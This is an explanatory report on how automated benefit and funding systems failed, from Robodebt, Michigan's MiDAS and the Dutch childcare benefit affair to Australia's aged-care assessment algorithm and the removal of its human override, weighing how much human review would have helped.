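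People with uneven earnings could avoid having their income averaged by uploading payslips, but most never managed to. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, while the reviews went back about five years. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would use the website. Letters to former recipients often went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had been through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

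iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as having "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled officers in another department while they prepared the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people.

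The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law. Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal were setting aside individual debts because an average alone couldn't prove what somebody had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging everybody else's income. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. The government stopped only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt.

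In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts raised under Robodebt at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It began refunding the money in 2020 and paid a further A$112 million under a settlement approved in 2021. After a royal commission uncovered new evidence, the parties agreed in 2025 on another A$475 million, which the court approved in June 2026.

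About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit, the settlement leaves roughly A$3,500 each if everyone qualifies. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who want an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, almost nine years after income averaging stopped. The New Daily puts Robodebt's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

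### Full recovery for small faults

The Dutch childcare benefit affair also began with a harsh rule, but officials and judges applied it as strictly as any computer could. Parents receive the benefit in advance, and the tax administration settles the exact amount later. Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves. From 2005 the administration read the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their whole share had no right to any benefit for that year.

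Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000 and the mother must pay the other €2,000, but she can document only €1,700 of her share. A proportionate rule might make her repay a few hundred euros, but the administration's rule would make her repay the full €10,000.

The benefits law had no general hardship clause that let officials reduce such a debt. Parents could object and then go to court, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, upheld the strict reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the administration could set a proportionate amount. Parliament added a hardship provision in 2020.

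Software mattered more in deciding whom to check. From 2013 a statistical model scored applications for risk and sent the highest scores to officials. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why the model had picked a case. They checked these cases under a rule that turned a minor fault into a ruinous debt.

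An in-house lawyer advised in 2017 that the administration had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not act. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which criticised parliament and the courts as well as the administration. The government resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims.

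A referral system would have done little for these parents before 2019. An official could have seen at once that demanding €10,000 over €300 of missing receipts was absurd, but would still have believed that the law required it.

### When the law changes and the software doesn't

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework had the opposite problem, because the law gave officials discretion that the software didn't allow for. The framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other requirements for their benefits, and repeated failures can lead to cancellation. Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel payments in certain cases. An amendment then made cancellation in those cases optional, so somebody had to consider whether it was right for each person.

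The employment department left the old instructions in place. The Ombudsman's 2025 report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, found that the system had cancelled the payments of 964 people between then and July 2024 without this consideration. In a submission to the Australian Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) note that the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful and that the 2026 budget lists the framework as an "unquantifiable liability".

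An official who considered the circumstances might still have cancelled some of the 964 people's payments, though it is unclear how many. The cancellations were unlawful regardless, because the amendment required judgment in every case, not only in unusual ones. A system that sent only novel cases to officials would have left the computer to decide most of the 964 cases.

Before April 2022 the same code had presumably complied with the law. Its behaviour would have looked the same after the new law made it unlawful, so testing it against the old specification would not have revealed the fault. To find it, someone had to compare the specification with the new law.

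### Reasonable rules, unusual people

Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main working-age benefit, is calculated from monthly earnings that employers report electronically. This works well for most people with a monthly salary. But some employers pay on the last working day of the month, and when a weekend makes that day earlier, two paydays can fall in one assessment month and none in the next.

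Danielle Johnson, a single mother who worked in a school kitchen, was one of four women who challenged this. Part of a parent's monthly earnings doesn't reduce the benefit, but she lost that allowance in each month with no recorded salary, which cost her about £500 a year. Her salary was steady and her employer's reports were accurate. The government argued that exceptions would be expensive to build into an automated system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to deal with the problem was irrational, and the government changed the regulations so that the department could move a salary into a different month.

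This is probably the clearest example of a novel case in the court records. The rule was sensible, the awkward combination of dates affected a minority, and an official with the power to move one payment could have fixed it. But estimates in the case put that minority at tens of thousands of people, and having an official move their salaries by hand every few months indefinitely would have made little sense.

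Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home. In Arkansas, nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care they got each week. In 2016 the state had the nurses fill in a long questionnaire instead, and an algorithm used the answers to put each person into one of 23 groups with fixed hours. The nurses couldn't change the result.

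Colin Lecher described the effects in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, published by The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. A nurse assessing one amputee recorded that the person had no foot problems. The answer was literally correct, but the nurse could see why it was useless, and under the old system could have allowed more hours.

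A state court struck down the Arkansas system in 2018 because officials hadn't properly consulted the public before adopting it. The ruling didn't establish how many people had been given the wrong number of care hours for their medical needs. Some people gained hours from the change and had no reason to sue.

### Errors in code and data

The Arkansas lawsuit also exposed ordinary mistakes. A contractor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. While preparing to testify, the algorithm's designer found that the software also handled diabetes incorrectly. Both errors involved conditions the designer had foreseen.

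Idaho used a statistical formula based on flawed data to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 many budgets fell sharply. Officials at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, so families couldn't tell which answer had reduced their budget or what to dispute. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented about 4,000 people, obtained the formula through the courts. Its experts found that the state had discarded most of its old records as incomplete or unreliable and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the system was arbitrary and violated the right to due process, meaning fair procedures before the state takes something away. A settlement the next year required a new system.

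Idaho officials should have had the authority to raise an individual's care budget, but each correction would have left the formula in place for everyone else. The state needed to compare the formula's predictions with the actual cost of people's care. Families could hardly do this without seeing the formula.

A coding error that favours claimants can last a long time. The Australian National Audit Office traced one in its audit of Australia's means-tested age pension. The error probably began with a software update in June 2010. When some people moved to the pension from another benefit, the software left their superannuation (retirement savings) out of the calculation, even though the agency already had the figures.

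The case that revealed the error dates from May 2019. The agency believed it had fixed the error in December 2019, but more cases appeared, and the error continued until a successful fix in December 2022. By then it had affected 175,032 people. The agency estimated the potential overpayment at A$37 million and eventually waived 26,409 overpayments worth A$19.8 million, an average of about A$750.

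Several safeguards failed to catch the overpayments to pensioners. The agency had planned to monitor the update closely in its first weeks and had specified rigorous tests, but the testing was inadequate. It trained staff to trust the system's calculations and gave them little practice in doing them by hand. Pensioners may not have noticed the extra money, and those who did had no reason to complain.

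The agency's random reviews also missed the error for twelve years. Reviewers rechecked between 3,311 and 3,908 pensioners in each year the auditors examined, and over the full period the samples probably included some affected people. If so, the reviewers may have relied on the same faulty calculation instead of working out the answer independently.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find and punish fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in his 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Employers reported wages by quarter. If an employer didn't break them down by week, the software divided the total evenly across the quarter's 13 weeks. Robodebt averaged income in the same way over a longer period, but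 Michigan used the averages to accuse people of fraud.

The software then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. Anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, was found guilty of fraud by default. So was anyone who chose "I needed the money", even if they had denied intending to mislead. The software searched six years of old claims, so many questionnaires went to people who had moved or had long since stopped checking their accounts.

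The penalty was up to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, was told to repay $7,095 and pay a $28,380 penalty after she failed to answer a questionnaire. She said she hadn't known about it, though records showed that somebody had checked her online account 22 times in the meantime. A staff member had opened her fraud case, but the decision still followed from her failure to respond.

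Staff could carry out most stages of a case, including the finding of fraud, but they used the same decision trees as the software. One contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they considered it too punitive, though that reluctance may have been the agency's most useful safeguard.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

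| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, that is about 44,100 reversals, or 70%. Investigators did better than the computer alone, though they may have had different cases. But 44% is still a terrible reversal rate for accusations of fraud. According to an interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter in 72% of the reversals where staff had taken part. The staff had accepted the same bad evidence as the software, which helps explain the high rate.

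An often-quoted error rate of 93% dates from when the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but hadn't intended to defraud anyone, so neither that figure nor the final 85% means that nearly everyone had claimed correctly. Software that compares wages with claims can't determine whether someone intended fraud.

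Estimates of human involvement also vary widely. The agency once suggested that only about 14.8% of findings might have been fully automatic, whereas the final review classed 64% of the unappealed ones as decided by computer. The gap probably depends on whether a staff member's click at an earlier stage counts as human involvement. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to problems importing data into MiDAS, which meant that the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

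Michigan said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared it (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024), while the state's review had covered 49,910. One reason for the difference is that a court excluded anyone from whom the agency had first collected money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In another case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not liable because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a breach of clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

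### A chatbot and the humanities grants

The most recent example of a weak human check involves a language model. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds research, museums and libraries, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly societies and authors sued, and their lawyers obtained documents and testimony showing how staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office set up by President Trump, had helped choose which grants to cancel.

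The staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit in 120 characters. The prompt didn't define DEI. One of the grants ChatGPT flagged was for a museum's heating and air-conditioning system, on the grounds that better preservation would help the museum reach diverse audiences.

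People were involved between the chatbot's answers and the letters. DOGE staff compiled the lists, and the letters carried the name of the agency's acting chairman. But they had little information to check the chatbot's answers against. A project description of a few sentences omits most of what is in a grant application, and a 120-character answer has no room for reasoning. The endowment's specialists had read the full applications before awarding the money. The plaintiffs argued that DOGE, which had no legal power over the grants, had made the real decisions.

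In July 2025 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the termination of grants to a group of authors, finding that they were likely to prove a First Amendment violation. That finding concerned the government's hostility to particular viewpoints, and it would have applied equally if an official had read every application in full. The evidence about ChatGPT shows only that staff sorted grants by asking it a vague question and that its answers were sometimes silly. It doesn't show how many grants would have survived a careful reading, since officials also cut projects that the chatbot had not flagged.

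### What a route for novel cases would have caught

A good process for referring novel cases to officials would have helped most where the rule was reasonable but the official knew relevant facts that the form did not record, and much less with the largest failures.

| Failure | Kind | Would a route for novel cases have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit paydays | Unusual cases | Yes, if an official could move a salary to another month |
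| Arkansas, the amputee | Unusual case | Yes, if the nurse could override the hours |
| Arkansas, cerebral palsy | Coding error | Partly: nurses could restore hours, but the code needed correcting |
| Idaho care budgets | Bad data | Partly, for families who knew how to ask |
| Age pension savings | Coding error | No: nobody had a reason to ask |
| Robodebt | Unlawful rule | Only for people who managed to use it |
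| MiDAS | Bad rule and a paper check | Little, while staff accepted averages and silence as proof |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Disproportionate rule and a weak check | Little, while officials thought the law forbade exceptions |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Rule out of step with the law | No: every case needed judgment |
| Humanities grants | Vague test and a paper check | No: the people with the final say had adopted the test |

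One obstacle to human review is the number of cases. At the pace officers checked files before Robodebt, the scheme's planned reviews would have taken 43 years. An agency that refers that many cases to people must either hire many more officials or make each review a formality.

Agencies can't rely on claimants to catch wrong decisions by appealing. In Michigan, people had appealed 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud findings that the agency accounted for, or about 7%. The state later reversed 44,100 of the findings that nobody had appealed. Many claimants had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal because they didn't know about the finding.

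But even a small number of referrals can reveal a bad rule if somebody looks for a pattern. The Australian tribunal members who rejected averaging were in effect telling the department repeatedly that the rule was wrong, but it treated each decision as a correction to one person's account. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules so that outside experts could examine them. These measures might have stopped Robodebt years earlier, and none of them requires anyone to recognise a novel case.

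### How far the evidence goes

These cases can't show how often automation fails, because governments hold inquiries into disasters and lawyers prefer cases with many victims and a plausible claim for money. A system that pays the right amount for twenty years prompts neither an inquiry nor a lawsuit. Failures can also go unnoticed, particularly if the errors are small, favour the claimant or affect people who can't get a lawyer.

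The published rates also measure different things. Michigan's 85% is a share of fraud findings, and the state didn't publish a matching rate for claims its software didn't flag. Australia has unusually good figures for its age pension, but the error rate depends on whether it is measured by pensioners or by money. From mid-2021 to mid-2024, about 30% of the pensioners in the random samples were receiving the wrong amount. Most errors were small, so they came to only 3% of the money, but that was still an estimated A$5 billion, made up of A$3.67 billion in overpayments and A$1.33 billion in underpayments.

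Brennan and colleagues cite the A$5 billion estimate as an example of what can go wrong with automated decisions, but the audit doesn't support that use of the figure. The estimate covers every kind of error, and the auditors identified undeclared or wrongly assessed assets and investment income as the biggest risks. It doesn't include the superannuation error, because the reviewers had missed it.

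Fair comparisons with officials are also rare. The same pension agency checked its officers' completed work and found that it fell short of the target of 95% correct. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had stopped its automatic fraud findings, administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the state agency's decisions that they reviewed. Those were contested cases, so the rate for all decisions was surely lower, but the agency still made errors without the automatic findings.

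The best example of automation reducing errors may be Portugal's electricity discount for poorer households, which electricity producers, rather than taxpayers, pay for. Families used to have to apply, and most of those who qualified didn't. In 2016 the government began checking electricity customers' details against tax and social security records and applying the discount automatically. The number of households receiving it rose from under 200,000 to around 700,000 within about a year. Automation doesn't explain the whole increase, because the government had also widened eligibility not long before. Still, the size of the increase suggests that the application process had wrongly excluded hundreds of thousands of families.

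Like Robodebt, the Portuguese system matched people's names against tax records. But it was used to find people the state owed help, and a family it missed was no worse off than before and could still ask for the discount.

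## What happened when Australia removed the human override from aged-care funding?

A family that Portugal's software missed could still ask an official for the discount. Older Australians who need care at home speak to a trained assessor, but since 1 November 2025 the assessor has had no power to change the funding level an algorithm sets. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which the federal government introduced to make funding more consistent. In an early trial, assessors could override its results. Governments seldom remove an override, so the case offers some evidence of how useful one is, though that evidence is less clear than either side in Australia tends to admit.

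### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

The assessor visits or telephones the applicant and asks about health, mobility and life at home. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), assessors can enter the answers in an online portal or an app, or write them on paper first. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and that about 24% of assessments are by telephone. The tool includes 11 clinically validated tests, and the assessor uses those that seem relevant.

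An algorithm then turns the answers into a classification. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers that became public under freedom-of-information law, describes three layers:

- what the person can and can't do
- how well existing help already meets the person's needs
- "compounding factors", which make care more complicated for this person than for others with similar abilities and similar help.

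The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but leave out the third, which consists of regression equations, formulas whose weights are estimated statistically from data. The tool is therefore a rule-based system with a small statistical model inside it.

The result is one of eight funding levels in the Support at Home programme, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing help. Another algorithm gives people who qualify for Support at Home a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding.

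Suppose two men can neither shower nor cook without help. One has a daughter who does both for him and the other has nobody, so the second layer separates them. If the assessor typed in a notes field that the daughter is moving away next month, the man's level wouldn't change, because free-text notes don't enter the calculation. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the inquiry that including the notes was "not practical", but that they help the assessor write a support plan. The plan can describe a need that the funding doesn't cover.

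An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they couldn't change the result. Atkinson replied that the decision was to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. So people still control the algorithm's inputs, but they can no longer change the funding level it sets.

### How the override disappeared

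The department began work on prototypes in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people and could override the result. A three-month national trial followed in April 2023.

The Medical Republic reports that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Greg Pugh, another department official, was asked who had made the decision and said only that it was "made by government". But according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, the department's guide for assessors from May 2025, about a year after that budget, still let them accept or adjust the tool's results. The software also had buttons for overrides.

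Just before the new programme began on 1 November 2025, the department issued a new edition of the assessment manual that limited overrides to residential care and short-term pathways, such as restorative or end-of-life care. Assessors could no longer use an override to change somebody's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The override button remained, and anyone who used it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor how often assessors used it and to speak to organisations whose staff did not follow the guidance.

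*DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that when The Medical Republic asked the department why the guidance had changed, the department cited the new legislation without explaining the change. According to the internal papers, delegates must classify people by the criteria in the Rules, and the department read section 81-10, which contains those criteria, as leaving no room for a different level. In March 2026, Scarr objected in *Senate Speech* that section 81-10 doesn't itself mention overriding. The department's reading is still plausible, since a rule that fixes the criteria for each level needn't add that officials must follow them. But the government wrote the Rules, so it had created the legal obstacle and could remove it.

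Some people who had worked on the tool felt misled. Lynda Henderson, a consultant and a member of the tool's design group, called the final system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026).

### What the trials tested

In staff briefings, the department defended removing the override by pointing out that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments in the 2023 trial. The consultancy Taylor Fry had independently reviewed those assessments, but its report, which is among the released papers, gives much less support for removing the human decision-maker than the briefings imply.

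Taylor Fry examined whether the data from 22,002 assessments were complete, reliable and representative enough to build a classification system, but didn't review the model that the department was building from them. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, and it thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before letting it affect funding. The review explicitly excluded the question of whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The reviewers understood that "substantial testing" would come first and would help determine how far a person kept the final say.

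The trial also produced little data from some tests. Assessors used each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale in fewer than 3% of assessments, or at most about 660. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests. Assessors also made little use of the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. These gaps matter more for applicants with unusual combinations of problems than for typical applicants, because the trial would have recorded few people with those combinations.

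The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. A test on old records can show which level the algorithm would have given each person, but not whether that level would have paid for enough care. According to The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from an opposition party, officials confirmed to senators that the algorithm now in use never had a live trial. This is consistent with the department's account, because the 2023 trial tested the tool's questions, and the algorithm that turns the answers into levels changed afterwards.

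Another weakness is that the developers had no direct measure of how much support people needed. Hal Swerissen, a health policy researcher, explains in Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* that experts estimated this from the answers to assessments. Even a perfect algorithm would therefore only reproduce the experts' estimates. If errors in the 11 tests are independent, they partly cancel out when the tool combines them into a total, rather than compounding as Swerissen argues, though a small error near a cut-off can still move someone a whole level. Swerissen's more serious objection is that no studies show how well such assessments predict which services people go on to use or how they fare.

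The most useful missing figure is the number of overrides in the trial. Neither the department's evidence nor the released papers show how often assessors changed the tool's result, in which direction, or whether a second clinician would have agreed. Without this information, nobody can compare the tool's accuracy with and without the override.

### The government's case for consistency

Pugh told the Senate inquiry that the old system wasn't working. Assessors had a lot of discretion, and people with similar clinical needs received very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25% of home care packages at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Pugh also said that $4 billion in unspent funds had built up in the old programme, which he took as a sign that some people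 had received more than they needed.

The gap between 25% and 60% is large enough that assessors' habits probably explain some of it, but the figures don't adjust for who applied. A state or territory with older or sicker applicants would have more approvals at level four even if every assessor used the same standard. The department could test this by giving assessors in different places the same written cases and comparing the levels they choose. The unspent money is also ambiguous, since people leave funds untouched when they can't find a care worker as well as when they don't need one.

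The algorithm guarantees that two people with identical answers get the same level, but two assessors can still record the same person differently, particularly if one visits the home and the other telephones. People with different needs can also get the same level if the answers leave something out.

The department could have limited discretion without abolishing it. The tool already required a reason for each override, and the department already had a plan to monitor overrides. It could have investigated organisations whose assessors used overrides to raise far more people's results than others did, or required a second signature for large changes.

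### Motor neurone disease and other hard cases

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and it can progress within months. Someone in the early stages may still be able to walk and dress without help. A tool that records what a person can do on the day of the assessment will tend to underestimate what they will need by the time the funding arrives. An experienced assessor would know from the diagnosis to expect greater needs.

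Scarr raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had sought additional support. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent their needs were (Liao, *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*). In April, the charity MND Australia had called for an examination of the algorithm as well as the complaints about it (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026).

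The new pathway makes a previously unanticipated case routine, which is sensible when the diagnosis is recognisable. It does nothing for people with other illnesses that worsen quickly, who have to wait until enough of them have suffered for the government to notice. In a petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, one campaigner describes a partner with a brain tumour who moved from level 3 of the old four levels to level 3 of the new eight, and received a fraction of the earlier support. This is only one side of one case, but it shows how changing the number of levels can hide a cut when a person's level number stays the same.

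Priority categories have caused as much anger as funding levels. HelloCare reports that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait, and that other people in their nineties learned they could wait a year. Overriding only the funding level would not have given them care sooner.

In April 2026 the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine wrote to ministers with a broader complaint, that the tool doesn't adequately capture frailty, which the society calls the leading predictor of hospital admission and death among older Australians. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*, the society also warned that the tool gives too little weight to poor sight and hearing, misses early signs of poor nutrition and doesn't screen properly for elder abuse.

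If the society is right about frailty, the tool has the same fault in every assessment of a frail person, and the remedy is to change its questions or weights. Until that happens, an override would help only the people whose assessors recognised their frailty and acted on it. The daughter's plan to move away is a different kind of problem, because no designer can add a question for every such fact.

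Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, had given the government more than 150 examples of people who received incorrect outcomes. Care providers are likely to report awards that are too low, because their clients then have less to spend, and have little reason to look for awards that are too high. The examples show that the tool sometimes makes mistakes, but not how often.

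### Why the review figures don't give an error rate

An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing for a review. In June 2026 Pugh told senators that assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since 1 November and that only 0.5% had led to a request for review. Liao puts the number of requests at 989, or 0.47% of that total.

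Wrong results can go unchallenged, so the tool isn't necessarily right 99.5% of the time. Many applicants are ill or confused, and some have no relative who can write a letter for them. Those who did want to challenge a result couldn't check the whole calculation, because the Rules leave out the equations in the third layer. People who received too much have no reason to complain. Some of the 212,549 had only just been assessed, so their 28 days had not run out when Pugh gave the figure.

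Critics most often compare the 989 requests with the 170 made in all of 2024–25. The 989 came in about seven months, so the monthly number rose from roughly 14 to roughly 140. The number of assessments explains little of this increase, because there were also more than 200,000 in the earlier year. But the increase doesn't show that results became ten times worse, because under the old system an assessor who thought a level was wrong could choose a different one before anyone had to complain. Once that was impossible, a formal review became the main way to dispute a level. The publicity must also have encouraged some people to request one.

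By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. Liao reports these outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The department changed the decision in 22% of all finalised requests, or 59% of the 224 in which it either affirmed or changed the decision. Either side can cite the figure that suits it, but neither figure is an error rate. The people who asked for a review were probably those with the strongest reasons to think something had gone wrong, so their results are weak evidence about the other 211,560 assessments. Some people who withdrew their requests may have accepted the result, while others may have given up or obtained a new assessment.

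The share also rose over time. By the earlier Senate hearing, the department had finalised 181 of about 800 requests and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. If both counts cover the same kind of request, it changed 108 of the next 425, or 25%. Reviewers may have become more willing to change decisions, or they may equally have dealt with the simplest requests first, such as those without legal standing.

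A review can also uphold a decision that is wrong for the person. A reviewer who applies the same Rules to the same answers should reach the same level, so many of the changes probably came from new or corrected answers.

To estimate an error rate, the department would need a random sample of completed assessments. Two clinicians should visit each person in the sample and choose a level without knowing the algorithm's. Their disagreement with each other would show how much of their disagreement with the algorithm is ordinary variation in judgment.

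### Edits, escalation and the Senate's bill

The government's first general concession was to make the inputs easier to correct. Delegates could already ask for correction of an error within 42 days. In June 2026 the department began letting them return a completed assessment to the assessor for changes. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a workaround that created inefficiencies and avoided the deeper questions about the tool.

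Correcting an answer helps only when the answer is wrong, and an assessor who thinks the funding level is too low may be tempted to change a true answer to overstate the person's needs. There is no published evidence that this happens, but an override with written reasons would be easier to audit than a changed answer about whether someone can climb stairs.

In June 2026, opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. The Senate passed it on the morning of 2 July, with only Labor, the governing party, voting against. The Australian Greens, who co-sponsored the bill, confirmed the date in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), issued that day.

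The bill would let a qualified assessor replace the algorithm's result if they judged that it understated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool had contributed, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a backdated reassessment. As Aged Care Insite describes the override, assessors could use it only to raise a result. This would protect people from awards that are too low, but it would leave awards that are too high uncorrected and raise total spending. If the programme's money is limited, other people could wait longer as a result.

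Sam Rae, the aged care minister, claimed that the bill would cost between $6 billion and $11 billion and add around five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. The five months may come from the backdated reassessments, since repeating all 212,549 assessments would take a little over five months at the rate of 40,000 a month that Pugh had given in June. If so, the estimate assumes that everybody would ask for a reassessment, which is very unlikely.

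The cost estimate is also hard to reconcile with Rae's view that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Correcting a small number of awards would not cost billions. The estimate makes sense only if assessors would raise funding for many people, either because the tool often gives too little or because assessors are too generous. The government presumably believes assessors are too generous, and the trial overrides might have helped to show whether that is true.

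On the morning of the vote, Rae promised a different remedy, new legislation that would let delegates escalate a case to the System Governor (the department's secretary), who could use discretion to decide it. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported that the concession did little to calm critics. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the move towards escalation "a sensible approach", but asked how appeals would work and how the process would handle people whose circumstances change.

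Escalation keeps discretion away from the thousands of assessors whose inconsistency worried the government, but it may be slow. If delegates escalated 1% of 40,000 assessments a month, the department would have to decide 400 cases a month. Up to early June, it had finalised an average of about 87 reviews a month. Escalation also depends on a delegate noticing that something is wrong. The assessor's free-text notes would help with this, since they may be the only record of the unusual fact.

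The Senate's bill has not become law. It needs the approval of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* reports that in August the Senate went further and passed a motion calling for an end to the tool, but the motion doesn't change the law either.

### The Ombudsman's report and the plans for 2027

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the tool in April 2026 and found, in a report on 26 October, that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main concerns were that assessors can't change a result even when they consider it clinically inappropriate, and that public information didn't adequately explain how answers lead to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department hadn't complied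 with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, one on explaining automated decisions and opening them to review, and one on having a body to audit them.

The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair. The equations are simple enough for an expert to follow, but outsiders couldn't examine them because the department hadn't published them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

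The investigation's finding is about how the department ran the system, and it would stand even if the tool turned out to be accurate for most people. The investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

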